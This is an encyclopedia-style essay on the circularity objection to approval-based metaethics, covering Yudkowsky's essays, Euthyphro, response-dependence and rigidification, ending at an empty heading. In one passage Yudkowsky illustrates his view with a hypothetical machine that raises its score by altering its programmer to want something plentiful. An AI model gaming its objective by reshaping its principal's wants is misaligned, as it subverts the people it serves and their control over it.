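# The circularity objection to defining morality by human approval

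## The objection and the terms it uses

The circularity objection is an argument in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral rightness is. It concerns theories on which an act is right because human beings approve of it, or because they would approve of it if they knew more and thought about it longer. Critics object that such theories leave no standard, apart from human approval, for that approval to meet. Talk about evolution shows the difficulty most plainly. Natural selection has no aims or feelings, yet it produced creatures who adopt other people's children, keep promises to the dying and think cruelty wrong. People find it remarkable that such a process produced creatures who care about the right things. But if "the right things" means "the things those creatures care about", the remark amounts to saying that evolution produced creatures who care about what they care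 about, which would be just as true of a species that cared only about killing its neighbours.

The objection appears in this form in a series of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence. His index to the series, *Metaethics Sequence*, dates most of the essays to between 20 June and 22 August 2008. In his dialogue *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* (2008), one speaker marvels at what evolution brought about, and a sceptical speaker asks, "Can you not see the circularity in your question?" Neither speaker is named, and Yudkowsky does not credit the objection to any critic outside the dialogue. In comments under the essays, readers raised related points, some of which were directed against Yudkowsky himself.

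Yudkowsky does not hold the view that the objection attacks. The philosopher Toby Ord once summarized his position as the claim that "I should do X" means that I would attempt X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this summary in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), replying that merely wanting something does not make it right. On his theory, "right" refers to a fixed set of questions, about such matters as people's safety, fun and control over their lives, and these questions stay the same even if people's wants change.

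### Approval, extrapolation and independent standards

Ethics asks which acts are right, such as whether a man may break a promise to visit his aunt so that he can go to a football match. Metaethics asks what makes an answer to that question correct. Two people can agree that he must visit his aunt, though one thinks promise-breaking is wrong because God forbids it and the other because humans disapprove of it. In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Yudkowsky says that his metaethics should leave his readers' moral convictions and arguments much as they were. The circularity objection is also a claim in metaethics. If it succeeds, it refutes one account of what makes kindness right, or one boast about how humans came to be kind, but kindness may still be right.

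An approval theory holds that an act is right because humans approve of it, or would under stated conditions. Politeness works this way. In a country where people take off their shoes at the door, doing so is polite because people there approve of it, and it makes little sense to suppose that the whole country has always been mistaken about this. An approval theorist thinks rightness is similar, but depends on the approval of humankind rather than of one country. Someone who believes in moral facts independent of human opinion could agree that humans at their best approve of all the right acts and no others, but would say that their approval reflects what is already right, as a good thermometer shows the temperature. The approval theorist holds that the approval makes the acts right.

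People approve of many things that they would condemn if they knew more. A man who cheers the mayor for cutting taxes may stop when he learns that the money came out of the budget for school meals. Extrapolation means working out what people would approve of if they knew more, reasoned better or reflected for longer. These corrections may be small, as in this example, or enormous. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky describes what two people are really arguing about when they argue over right and wrong, and he imagines them knowing every empirical fact and thinking for a million years.

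An independent standard is a standard of rightness whose content and authority do not come from what humans approve of or prefer. Independent content is easy to picture. If a town council votes that its footbridge can carry a lorry, the vote does not change how much weight the bridge can hold. Independent authority is harder to picture, because authority is whatever makes a standard one that people ought to follow. Yudkowsky imagines a great light in the sky that tells humans that pain is better for them than happiness and that they should kill babies. The content of this order would not depend on human approval, but he points out that following it would still be the follower's own decision. So anyone who claims to have found a standard outside humanity must still explain why people should follow it.

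### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the objection runs as follows.

1. An act is right because extrapolated human approval picks it out.
2. A process can hit or miss a target only if someone could, at least in principle, identify the target apart from the result of the process.
3. Evolution produced the dispositions from which human approval comes. So, if (1) is true, nobody can identify a moral target apart from evolution's result.
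4. Praise for evolution's having produced creatures with the right values therefore refers back to those values, and measures the result against itself.

Ordinary experience supports step 2. An archer who shoots at the side of a barn and then paints a bullseye around the arrow has shown no skill, because the position of the bullseye depends on where the arrow landed. The problem isn't that he painted it after the shot. A judge who arrived afterwards with somebody else's drawing of where the bullseye should go could still measure how far the arrow had missed. Yudkowsky gives a neater example in *Morality as Fixed Computation*. He compares an ordinary calculator, which computes the sum of 2 and 3, with one that computes the answer to "What does this calculator output when you press 2, + and 3?" Any number the second calculator displays, whether five or ninety, is the correct answer to its question.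 Nobody can fail by such a standard, so meeting it does not count as success.

Step 3 is less secure than it looks, because it moves from a claim about what makes acts right to a claim about what anyone can identify. An approval theorist might accept the first claim and resist the second. If human approval, fully extrapolated, favours relieving pain, she can write down "relieve pain" and judge natural selection by that standard without mentioning human approval. Natural selection does badly by it, since elephants starve when their teeth wear out, as the marvelling speaker in *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* complains. Human beings do rather better. Her critic will answer that she chose "relieve pain" only because human approval favours it, and that human approval is the product being assessed. Much of the dispute depends on whether this answer is a good one.

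The conclusion applies only to the values of humankind as a whole, extrapolated as far as the theory requires. Individuals and whole societies can still fall short of those values. Yudkowsky's usual example of moral progress is the end of slavery: people once thought they should enslave defeated enemies, and they were mistaken. An approval theorist can agree, provided those people would have condemned slavery had they known more and thought longer. But if the argument is sound, she cannot say that the fully extrapolated approval of humankind is itself a success, because she has no other standard to compare it with.

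### Causing a value and justifying it

The sceptic in Yudkowsky's dialogue explains friendship by the advantage that allies gave hunter-gatherers, and a mother's love by the genes she shares with her children. These are causal explanations of how people came to value something, and they leave open whether it is worth valuing.

*The Meaning of Right* illustrates the difference between causes and reasons with a child lying on a railway track as a train approaches. Pressing a button pulls a string, which flips a switch, which stops the train and saves the child. The reasons for acting run in the opposite order to the causes. One should flip the switch because that saves the child, pull the string because that flips the switch, and press the button because that pulls the string. Someone may then ask why the child should live. "Because natural selection favoured ancestors who protected children"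 may be true, but it explains only how the person asking came to want the child saved. If they had begun to doubt whether the child's life mattered, it would give them no reason to think it did.

Confusing the two can lead someone to conclude wrongly that a value is sound, or that it is worthless, because evolution instilled it. Against the first conclusion, Yudkowsky denies that there is any general principle that people should do what evolution programmed them to do. The second conclusion commits the genetic fallacy, the error of judging a belief by its origin alone. In *Could Anything Be Right?* (2008), Yudkowsky adds that a person who throws out everything evolution gave her throws out her whole brain, including the intuition that evolution is a poor source of morality.

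The origin of a belief does sometimes matter, though. Someone who learns that she read the time off a stopped clock has good reason to check the time again, even though the clock may happen to be right. Evolutionary debunking arguments use the same reasoning to conclude that our moral beliefs are unjustified, because evolution shaped them regardless of whether they were true. These arguments are strongest against someone who believes in a moral standard independent of human approval, because she accepts that our beliefs could fail to match it. They are much weaker against an approval theory, which has no such standard.

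### Four circles

People who call approval theories circular may mean any of four faults, and answering one often doesn't answer the others.

A definitional circle is a definition that uses the concept it defines. If "right" means "what people judge to be right", someone who did not already know the meaning of "right" could not learn from the definition what those people were judging. An approval theorist avoids this circle if she can describe approval without using the word "right", for example as a warm feeling towards an act or a readiness to encourage others in it. Step 1 of the argument is circular in this sense only if "approve of" means "think right".

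Extrapolation introduces another circularity in the choice of method. Someone has to decide what information people get, which changes of mind count as better reasoning and which as brainwashing, and when the reflection should stop. If she chooses a procedure because it leads people to condemn slavery, she has used a view about what is right to choose the test for what is right. A reader of *The Meaning of Right* raised a similar objection with Yudkowsky. The reader compared a formula that adds up happiness, survival, justice and individuality with one that adds up submission, the conquest of heathens and the worship of God. He complained that Yudkowsky had only replaced the question of which acts are right with the question of which formula to follow.

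The numbered argument depends on the idea of a retrospective target, which people can identify only by looking at where the process ended up. The archer's bullseye, drawn around the arrow after it lands, is one example. A good definition can also produce a retrospective target. In roulette, the winning number is defined as whichever number the ball lands on, so the ball's landing on the winning number is not an achievement.

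A justificatory circle arises when someone defends a set of values by appealing to those same values. Asked why kindness is good, a kind person says that it prevents suffering, which satisfies people who already care about suffering. Yudkowsky admits to such a circle and thinks it is unavoidable, since no argument could make a rock moral. He insists that the circle still allows people to correct their values. A man who finds interracial marriage disgusting can weigh his disgust against the rest of what he values, notice that a marriage between consenting adults hurts no one, and decide that the disgust was a bad guide. A reader of *Morality as Fixed Computation* objected that nobody can objectively show one set of ethical concerns to be more correct than another, except by the standards of those sets themselves.

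A theorist can avoid one kind of circularity and still face another. Believers in an independent standard avoid the problem of retrospective targets, because their standard does not depend on how humans turned out. But they can recognise that standard only through human judgement, so they still face the justificatory circle. An approval theorist who removes the circularity from her definition has yet to solve the problem of retrospective targets.

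### Which step each reply denies

Strong moral realists, who believe that moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks or wants, deny step 1. They think evolution could have produced creatures with the wrong values, so it is a substantial claim that it did not. They need to explain how natural selection, which favours whatever leaves more descendants, brought human beliefs anywhere near the moral facts. Philosophers who try to specify a moral target in another way, such as by what any reasoning agent would have to accept, also deny step 1.

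Yudkowsky also denies it as worded, on different grounds. He ties the word "right" to the standard humans actually have, so it keeps that meaning when we describe worlds where humans differ. Philosophers call this rigidification. If people had evolved to enjoy murder, murder would still have been wrong in our sense of the word. If that is correct, human psychology explains why we use this standard, but the standard itself does not refer to human psychology, so step 3 no longer follows.

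An approval theorist who wants to keep step 1 can use extrapolation to challenge step 3. What people would approve of after long reflection may be far from anything they approve of now, so present-day humans could get morality wrong. Extrapolation helps less with evolution, because the reflection still starts from dispositions that evolution supplied.

Step 2 is hard to deny, but one can deny that it applies. A farmer can be thankful for rain without supposing that it was aimed at his field. Likewise, someone who calls the arrival of love in the universe a moral miracle, as the marvelling speaker does at the end, may be expressing how much she values love without claiming that evolution aimed to produce it.

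Finally, someone can accept all four steps without seeing the last as a problem. If she thinks people have only their own values to judge by, she will not count the lack of any other test as a defect in those values. But she can then no longer claim that evolution gave human beings the right moral nature, or that their moral nature is a sign that anything guided evolution.

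## When defining right by what people think right says nothing

On the simplest approval theory, an act is right if and only if people think it right. The word "right" appears on both sides, so this is the plainest form of circular definition. In *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), Yudkowsky uses a dispute over a pie to explain what is wrong with such definitions. Three people come across the pie at exactly the same moment, on unowned land. Zaire wants the whole pie. Yancy thinks a third each is fair. Xannon thinks the fair division is the one that takes equal account of everybody's ideas about what is fair.

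Yudkowsky agrees with Yancy. None of the three did any work for the pie, so none has a stronger claim than the others, and he thinks the fair division in this case is into thirds. He doesn't think equal shares are always fair. If there were only enough pie to keep one of them alive, a more developed idea of equity might lead them to draw lots.

Zaire could complain that Yudkowsky has won the argument by choosing a definition that suits him. Xannon's proposal seems to avoid this complaint, since it gives everyone a say in what counts as fair. Yudkowsky replies that defining fairness as what everyone thinks is fair has the same structure as "Fzeem is what everyone thinks is fzeem". Someone who reads that sentence can't tell whether fzeem is a colour, a virtue or a food. If she asks other people who have only the same sentence to go on, they can't tell her either.

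"Fair is what everyone thinks is fair" sounds much less hopeless, and Yudkowsky uses numbers to explain why. Suppose a teacher defined the counting numbers as whatever anyone thinks is a number. Most adults would find this odd but understandable because they already have 0, 1, 2 and so on in mind, but a child who had never counted would learn nothing from it. Likewise, adults who hear Xannon's proposal already connect fairness with something like equal portions, and they read that idea into the definition without noticing.

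### Working out Xannon's answer

Xannon's proposal has more content than the sentence about fzeem, because Zaire and Yancy have opinions of their own about the pie. Suppose that taking equal account of everyone's ideas means averaging the three proposed divisions, including Xannon's. Write Z for Zaire's proposal, Y for Yancy's and x for Xannon's. Xannon's answer must equal the average of all three:

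x = (Z + Y + x)/3

Although x appears on both sides, the equation has exactly one solution. Multiplying by three and subtracting x gives 2x = Z + Y, so x = (Z + Y)/2. Xannon's answer is therefore halfway between the other two. Zaire proposes the whole pie for himself and Yancy proposes a third for each person, so Xannon must conclude that Zaire should get two thirds and he and Yancy a sixth each.

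Xannon could also get there by trial and error. If he starts by proposing the whole pie for himself, the average of the three proposals gives Zaire 4/9. If he adopts that average as his new proposal and averages again, Zaire's share rises to 16/27. Zaire's share approaches 2/3 wherever Xannon starts, because each round closes two thirds of the remaining gap.

The result changes if other people also give up their own opinions and defer to the average.

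| Who defers to the average | Zaire's share | Yancy's share | Xannon's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xannon only | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Xannon and Yancy | all | none | none |
| Xannon and Zaire | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| All three | any | any | any |

If Xannon and Yancy both defer, the equation becomes x = (Z + 2x)/3, and the only solution is x = Z. Zaire gets the whole pie because only his opinion doesn't depend on the others'. If all three defer, the equation becomes x = (x + x + x)/3, which is true for any x, including equal shares or giving everything to Yancy. Any division they agreed on would count as fair, but they would have no reason to agree on one rather than another. They are in the same position as the people asking each other about fzeem.

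So this kind of circle is harmless when something outside it determines the answer. When only Xannon defers, Zaire's appetite and Yancy's belief in equal shares determine the answer. The moral content comes from those two opinions, and averaging only combines them. The averaging itself rests on the moral assumption that everyone's opinion should count equally. If Xannon counted Zaire's opinion twice because Zaire was the hungriest, Zaire's share would rise to 7/9, and the phrase "what everyone thinks is fair" doesn't determine which weighting is correct.

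Averaging also favours people who exaggerate. A reader of Yudkowsky's earlier dialogue with the same three characters, *The Bedrock of Fairness* (2008), pointed out that Zaire could wait for the others to speak and then claim everything. If both had proposed equal shares, this would get him 5/9 of the pie. The reader suggested that Xannon and Yancy should each claim as much for themselves as Zaire claims for himself, which would bring everyone back to a third. If Xannon instead ignored demands made in bad faith, he would be relying on an idea of fairness that he did not get by averaging.

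The same is true of "right". Suppose a woman wonders whether she may read her daughter's diary. If right acts are those that people think right, she has to find out what people think, and her neighbours, if they hold the same theory, have to find out what she thinks. A town where everyone thinks it right to read the diary satisfies the definition, as does one where everyone thinks it wrong. In real life the neighbours would have other reasons to consider, such as the girl's trust in her mother, or signs that the girl was in danger. But then her trust and safety decide the question, and what people think only shows how many of them found those reasons convincing.

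### Describing approval without moral words

A reductive approval theory avoids the circle by describing approval in non-moral terms, such as wanting people to do an act or liking to see it done. Someone with no concept of fairness could then discover whether Yancy's division was fair by finding out how people felt about it.

A commenter on LessWrong, the forum that carries Yudkowsky's essays, defended a definition of this kind. The commenter suggested that people judging behaviour are trying to work out what they would prefer if they had no personal stake, and insisted that this was not circular. Zaire, for example, would have to ask how he would like three strangers to divide a pie. He might get the answer wrong by failing to set his own hunger aside, so the definition leaves room for mistakes. The commenter also thought that one could define morality as whatever triggers people's moral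 sense. That would be circular only if someone then defined the moral sense as the sense that morality triggers, and one can avoid this by using examples to identify the moral sense, such as what people feel when they see a man kick a dog.

Another commenter objected that this was a theory of morality and not a definition of "moral", since someone could understand the word and still reject the theory. That seems correct, but it doesn't make the theory circular again. People understood the word "water" long before chemists discovered that water is H2O, which is why the discovery was informative. Similarly, an approval theorist can say she is explaining what rightness consists in, whatever ordinary speakers have in mind when they use the word "right".

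The defender of the definition is therefore right about circularity. But a reductive theorist must still say which attitude counts, because people often have several attitudes to the same act. A smoker may like her cigarette and want another while disapproving of her smoking. If the theorist picks the attitude people have when they judge an act right, she has used the word "right" again. If she picks guilt and resentment, she must describe guilt without calling it the sense of having done wrong. She might manage this by listing the situations that produce the attitude and the praise, blame and apologies that follow from it. Even then, a parent may ask why that attitude should decide how she treats her daughter.

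At the start of the twentieth century, the philosopher G. E. Moore turned questions like this one into a general argument, now called the open question argument. If "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether a pleasant thing is good would be like asking whether an unmarried man is a bachelor, which nobody who understands the words can sensibly ask. But someone who knows that a thing is pleasant can still sensibly ask whether it is good. Moore thought the same was true of every definition of "good" in other terms, such as "what people desire", and concluded that "good" has no definition. A reductive approval theory of "right" invites the same question, because someone who knows that people have this feeling about an act can still sensibly ask whether the act is right.

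Yudkowsky explains why the question seems open in a way that does not support Moore's conclusion. He says that when people feel something is right, their feelings are about things like life, happiness and friendship, and include no description of how those feelings work. If somebody wrote out a complete and correct account of what makes the feelings accurate, people would not recognise it as a description of what they care about, so they would keep asking whether the things it favoured were really right. If this is correct, a question that seems open is only weak evidence against a reductive definition.

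But it is no evidence for one, and Yudkowsky does not think a feeling can settle what is right simply by occurring. He draws an analogy with the pleasure he takes in an unexpectedly short or general mathematical proof. Someone might define an elegant proof as one that gives mathematicians this pleasure. But if a surgeon rewired his brain so that he got the pleasure from proofs with a lot of vowels, Yudkowsky says, those proofs would not become elegant. A reductive approval theorist has to explain why moral approval is different or accept that rewiring people could change what is right.

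### Keeping the circle, as with colours

Non-reductive approval theorists admit that nobody can explain what moral approval is without using moral words, but they deny that this is a fault. They usually compare values with colours. According to *Looks as Powers* (Pettit 2003), many philosophers hold that an object is red if and only if it would look red to normal observers in normal conditions. They think that anyone who understands the word "red" can know this without examining any red objects. This claim can't teach the word to someone blind from birth, who doesn't know what it is for something to look red, but it may still be true of redness. Philosophers call a property response-dependent if, like colour on this view, it is partly a matter of how suitable observers respond.

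The resemblance to fzeem can be very close. On one account of looks that Pettit describes, a tomato looks red to someone if seeing it leads her to believe that it is red, whatever else she believes about it. Red things are then the things that normal people believe to be red when they see them. This isn't empty, because tomatoes produce the belief and lettuces don't. A shopper forms her belief from the light the tomato reflects into her eyes, not by asking what other shoppers think, just as Zaire and Yancy had their own answers about the pie. A child can learn the word "red" by noticing what adults call red because the adults are responding to what they see, whereas if they were all just copying one another, she could learn only whom to copy.

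John McDowell applied the comparison to values in his essay "Values and Secondary Qualities" (1985). He was replying to J. L. Mackie, who thought objective values would be so unlike everything else in the universe that we should conclude there aren't any, and that people are mistaken to assume them in everyday moral talk. McDowell argued that Mackie was treating values as if they had to resemble shapes, which we can describe without mentioning how they look or feel to anyone. We can't explain what redness is without mentioning how red things look, yet a tomato in a dark cupboard is still red. McDowell thought values could be real in the same way, even though we can understand them only by reference to human responses.

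David Wiggins, an English philosopher, defended a similar view in "A Sensible Subjectivism?" (1987). He compared goodness with funniness. It is hard to explain what makes something funny without mentioning amusement, or what amusement is without mentioning that people find things funny. People learn about both together. They hear jokes, have the ones they miss explained, and come to laugh at cleverer jokes and stop laughing at stupid ones. Wiggins accepted that this account was circular and did not offer it as a reduction, but he thought it could still show how a property and a response fit together and how people improve their sense of both.

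McDowell noticed a difference between values and colours. A red object merely causes people to have certain experiences, whereas a brave act merits admiration. Similarly, harmless spiders cause fear in many people but don't merit it, and still wouldn't if everybody was afraid of them. If right acts are the ones that merit approval, a whole society can approve of the wrong things. The theory that right acts are whatever people think right doesn't allow for that.

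The word "merits" is itself evaluative, and critics disagree about how much this weakens McDowell's reply to Mackie. López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, finds two ways to interpret the reply. On one, McDowell shows that values are real but fails to answer Mackie's argument. On the other, he answers Mackie but puts the reality of values in doubt. McDowell could face this dilemma because merit can be understood in two ways. If kindness merits approval whatever anyone feels about it, then merit is the sort of thing that Mackie found so strange. If merit depends only on how people are disposed to react, it is not strange, but it becomes difficult to explain how everyone could be wrong.

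An odd case suggests that leaving moral words out of a definition can make it false. Imagine a demon who will torture a woman unless she admires his saucer of mud. She has an excellent reason to admire the mud, but the mud is worthless. So we can't define admirable things as whatever people have reason to admire. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen discussed a repaired definition in 2006, which adds that the reasons must come from the features that make the thing valuable. The demon's threat isn't one of the mud's valuable features, so the repaired definition gives the correct answer about the mud. But it is circular, because it contains the word "valuable". An approval theorist who wants to exclude bribes and threats as sources of approval may face a similar choice between a definition that avoids moral words and one that gives the correct answers.

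### Testing whether a circular definition is acceptable

Lloyd Humberstone pointed out in 1997 that a definition can contain the word it defines and still be usable. This challenged the assumption, common among philosophers, that a circular definition can't tell anyone anything. Humberstone objected only to inferential circularity, where nobody can establish that something meets the definition without first establishing that the defined word applies to it. In 2002, Rosanna Keefe took up the question of when circularity matters.

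Burgess (2008), in *When is circularity in definitions benign?*, illustrates the difference with two silly definitions of a cow. Under the first, an animal is a cow if and only if a particular man knows that it is a cow. Nobody can know what is false, so confirming that he knows Bessie is a cow requires confirming that she is one. This makes the definition inferentially circular. The second definition replaces "knows" with "believes". One can find out what the man believes by telephoning him, without seeing Bessie. This definition is inaccurate, because he might mistake a bull for a cow in bad light, but someone could use it.

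"An act is right if and only if people think it right" passes this test. A pollster can find out what people think about reading diaries without having a view herself. But the people she polls can't use the definition to decide what to tell her. Zaire, Yancy and Xannon have the same problem when all three defer to the average. A bystander could record any division they agreed on, but they would have no way to arrive at one. Humberstone's test is too lenient for "right" in this respect, because the people who most need to know whether an act is right are usually the ones deciding what to think about it.

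A theorist might say instead that an act is right if people of good judgement would think it right. This definition is circular if she defines people of good judgement as those who approve of the right acts, because she has to know which acts are right before she can identify the judges. She can avoid this by defining them as people who are calm, well informed and have nothing to gain. That leads to ideal observer theories, in which the approval of imaginary judges determines what is right, and she then has to defend her list of qualifications.

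The version that uses "merits" is harder to assess. Asking whether visiting one's aunt merits approval seems to be the same as asking whether it is right, which would make the definition inferentially circular. A defender can reply that one may recognise something in an act's favour before reaching a verdict on the whole act. An art critic may say that the contrast of blue and orange contributes to a painting's beauty and still conclude that the painting is not beautiful. Similarly, a man whose son is ill can see that his promise counts in favour of visiting his aunt before he has decided whether he should go. So there is something he can find out before he reaches the verdict. But seeing the promise as counting in favour of the visit is already a moral judgement, even if it is a smaller one.

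Burgess argues that Humberstone's test is too strict in another respect, because familiar definitions of colours fail it. They can fail because they use the word "normal". To establish for certain that a tomato looks red to a normal observer, one might need to check that the observer's eyes are normal, perhaps by checking that red things look red to her. But a shopper just looks at the tomato and calls it red, and she is entitled to do so unless she has reason to suspect the lighting or her eyesight. Burgess concludes that we should ask what entitles people to call things red, rather than what would guarantee that they are correct. By that standard, defining red by how things look is not inferentially circular.

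Much the same happens with moral judgements. A woman who sees a man take a wallet from a sleeping passenger's coat thinks it wrong without first examining her own competence as a moral judge. If she learns that the passenger had stolen the wallet from him an hour before, she may change her mind. The comparison works less well when people disagree. Two shoppers who can't agree about the colour of a jumper can take it to the window. If that doesn't help, an optician can find out whether one of them is colour-blind by checking whether he can tell apart patterns that most people can, without knowing the colour of the jumper. Yancy and Zaire may agree about the size of the pie, how they found it and how hungry each of them is, and still disagree about what is fair. Nobody can test which of them has a defective sense of fairness without already having a view on how people should divide pies.

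Burgess also distinguishes between using a definition to teach someone a new word and using it to bring out what people who know the word already understand. "Right acts are those that merit approval" doesn't help a beginner, but it may well state a truth that competent speakers recognise. Believers in an independent standard recognise it too, and say that right acts merit approval because they are right. An approval theorist who holds that human approval makes acts right therefore needs an account of approval that does not already depend on their being right. The reductive theory gives her one, but she then has to explain why that particular attitude should have any authority.

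## Whether approval makes an act right, and the reply that fixes the standard

A theorist who can describe approval without using moral words must still explain how approval could make an act right. Plato raised a similar question about the gods in *Euthyphro*. Euthyphro is prosecuting his own father over the death of a labourer, certain that this is pious. When Socrates presses him to define piety, he answers that pious acts are those that all the gods love. Socrates then asks whether the gods love these acts because they are pious, or whether they are pious because the gods love them.

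Euthyphro defines piety as what the gods love, but he also agrees that the gods love pious acts because they are pious. Socrates points out that he can't hold both views. If being pious is the same as being loved by the gods, then the gods love pious acts because they love them, which explains nothing. Socrates concludes that Euthyphro has mentioned something that happens to pious acts but hasn't told him what piety is.

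The question is just as awkward when human beings replace the gods. Is it right to pull a drowning man out of a canal because people approve of it, or do people approve of it because it is right? An approval theorist gives the first answer, and a believer in an independent standard gives the second. Ordinary explanations seem to favour the second. Unless she did it to impress people, a woman who jumped in to save the man would explain that he was drowning, not that people approve of rescues.

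### What a pill could change

Yudkowsky describes the usual modern version of Plato's question in *By Which It May Be Judged*. An atheist asks a believer whether slaughtering babies would be good if God commanded it. A believer who says no has admitted that God's commands are not what makes acts good. We can test human approval the same way, by asking whether an act would become right if people's feelings about it changed. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky imagines being slipped a pill that makes him want to kill people. Suppose everyone took such a pill and came to approve of murder as well as want to commit it. If approval makes acts right, the pill would have made murder right. Most people would say that murder was still wrong and that the pill had only made people approve of it.

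According to *Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts*, people are adamant that the same things would have been right and wrong even if their moral sentiments had been different, which is a problem for anyone who thinks that moral truths depend on our emotional responses. Koons, in *Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, thinks that such theories probably imply that there are possible worlds where humans have different moral emotions and kicking dogs is morally required.

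An approval theorist might answer that drugged approval doesn't count, just as the colours people see on LSD don't determine a wall's colour. But Koons's example involves no drug. Humans who had evolved to enjoy kicking dogs would be as sober and healthy as we are, and they might still approve of it after learning every fact about dogs.

Some judgements do depend on people's feelings. A reader of *Morality as Fixed Computation* asked whether anyone would turn down a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Most of us would take it, and would then have a good reason to order the juice. Another reader thought that moral judgements might work like tastes. If he wanted a friend to choose rocky road ice cream over almond praline, he would mention that it contains walnuts. He wouldn't add "and you like walnuts", just as a woman arguing for a rescue wouldn't mention her own approval.

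Yudkowsky answered him in a comment under *Inseparably Right; or, Joy in the Merely Good* (2008). He suggested asking whether it would be right for him to choose the praline if he came to prefer almonds. It would, so his liking for walnuts was part of his reason all along, even if nobody mentioned it. But murder would not be right if he came to prefer it. The pill example therefore counts against approval theories and also gives us a way to find out which of our judgements are about our own preferences.

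### Judging other worlds by the standard we actually have

The usual reply to the pill depends on the word "actually". If everyone had been seven feet tall, a man of six feet two would have been shorter than the average in that world, but taller than the average height that people actually have. Philosophers call each complete way things could have been a possible world, and Saul Kripke called an expression rigid if it refers to the same thing in every possible world where that thing exists. "The average height that people actually have" is rigid, but "the average height" isn't, because it refers to different heights in different worlds.

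Martin Davies and Lloyd Humberstone studied the logic of "actually" in their paper "Two Notions of Necessity" (1980), and several philosophers have used the word to protect morality from changes in human feeling. Vallentyne's *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995) explains that response-dependent accounts often say something has a property if any being of a certain sort would respond to it in a certain manner when presented with it under certain conditions. In an approval theory, the beings are humans and the response is approval. Anyone who applies the theory to an imaginary world has to decide which humans to consult.

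Take a world in which humans evolved to approve of kicking dogs. Write w for the world described.

- Without rigidification, an act is right in w if and only if the humans in w would approve of it. The humans in this world approve of kicking dogs, so kicking dogs is right there.
- With rigidification, an act is right in w if and only if humans as they are in the actual world would approve of it, as it happens in w. We don't approve of what happens to those dogs, so kicking them is wrong there.

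The same procedure implies that murder would still be wrong if everyone took the pill. When we imagine that world, we judge its murders by what people in our world approve of, and people in our world condemn murder. The drugged people's approval doesn't affect the verdict, just as the seven-footers' height doesn't affect our actual average.

Fixing the standard to the actual world isn't enough, because what people approve of in the actual world can change. If someone hands out the pills next Tuesday, people in the actual world will then approve of murder. *Moral Value, Response-Dependence, and Rigid Designation* (2020) gives the real example of slavery, which would remain immoral even if everyone came to accept it in the future. So the theorist has to fix a time as well. If she fixes the standard to what people approve of when they speak, then a slave-owner who called slavery right in 1750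 was talking about what people approved of in 1750, and what he said may have been true. She can avoid this by appealing to what people would approve of after learning and reflecting, as long as people in 1750 and people today would end up approving of the same things.

Toby Ord asked Yudkowsky a similar question. If someone's preferences change, did she mean something different by "I should" before and after, or was she mistaken at one of those times? Ord also asked whether it matters if the change happened only because she got better information. A theorist who wants to count the end of slavery as progress and the pill as corruption has to explain how they differ, and the word "actually" doesn't explain that.

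Rigidification also weakens the link between approval and rightness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Sentimentalism* gives a basic formula for response-dependent theories, which says that necessarily, or a priori, an action has a moral property if and only if a certain subject would have a certain response to it in certain circumstances. To know something a priori is to know it without investigating the world. A theorist who rigidifies can still claim to know a priori that people, in suitable conditions, approve of right acts. But she denies that this is necessary, since the dog-kickers approve of wrong ones. She can therefore say that humans could have had the wrong values, but not that they might, for all we know, turn out to have the wrong values now.

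### Yudkowsky's fixed computation

Yudkowsky also keeps the standard the same from one imagined world to another, but he leaves approval out of it. He explains the difference in *The Meaning of Right* using functions, which take inputs and return outputs. We could treat "sexy" as a function with two inputs, the admirer and the person admired. If we instead fix one particular taste, which he labels Sexiness_20934, the function needs only the person admired. He thinks "right" takes only the situation as input, not the person judging it. The output depends on whether anyone died, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, whether justice has been done, and much else that he can't list.

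When he imagines having taken the pill, he applies this same function to the imagined situation. People die in it, so the killing is wrong. He might still kill people, but he says something other than morality would then be controlling his actions.

People's wants can still matter. If a woman hates surprise parties, a party will make her miserable, and her misery counts against holding it. Her wants are part of the situation being judged, but they don't change the standard. A reader of *Morality as Fixed Computation* tested this with a case in which someone reprogrammed everyone to like murdering and being murdered. Another reader suggested putting these people in a simulation, where they could enjoy what they believed was murder while nobody died. That seems a sensible way to serve their happiness while still objecting to killing, and it doesn't require us to adopt their standard.

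Yudkowsky says he came to his view by thinking about how to build a machine that does what its programmer wants. Suppose the machine scores 20 if the programmer weakly wants one item and 20 of them exist, and 60 if he strongly wants another and 30 of those exist. If the first item is hard to obtain, the machine can score higher by altering the programmer until he strongly wants something plentiful, such as iron atoms, and then supplying it. This succeeds by the test of giving him what he wants. But people don't judge the future this way. If they did, Yudkowsky points out, they would welcome being changed to want something easy to obtain.

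One can object that human brains carry out these moral computations, so rightness must depend on brains. Yudkowsky replies, in his comments under *Inseparably Right*, that a calculator's output depends on its transistors, but the sum it computes when adding 2 and 3 isn't about transistors. His later essay *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics* describes a cosmic ray that hits a transistor and makes a calculator show 1959 instead of 1957. We count this as an error because we have the original sum in mind. In the same way, the pill would make his brain give wrong answers to moral questions.

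He also explains how rightness could be a genuine property without being an extra ingredient in things. Imagine someone whose brain automatically notices what remainder a group of objects leaves when divided by five, though she has never learned to count. Seventeen apples seem to her to have something in common with two apples. She would be mistaken to think this is a further physical feature of the apples, like an electric charge. But seventeen does leave a remainder of two, and she can be wrong about a particular heap. Yudkowsky thinks people perceive rightness in much the same way, without access to the computation behind it.

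One part of Yudkowsky's account is harder to separate from human psychology. He includes in the function the moral arguments that would sway him if he heard them. His present values therefore only approximate what is right, which lets him admit to moral mistakes. But whether an argument would sway him is a fact about his mind. If the function contains such facts, his view is closer than it first appears to the one Ord attributed to him, on which "I should" concerns what a person would attempt if fully informed. The main difference is that Yudkowsky holds the starting point fixed, so a pill that made him vulnerable to arguments for murder would not make those arguments good.

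### His answer to Moore and his objection to "rigid designation"

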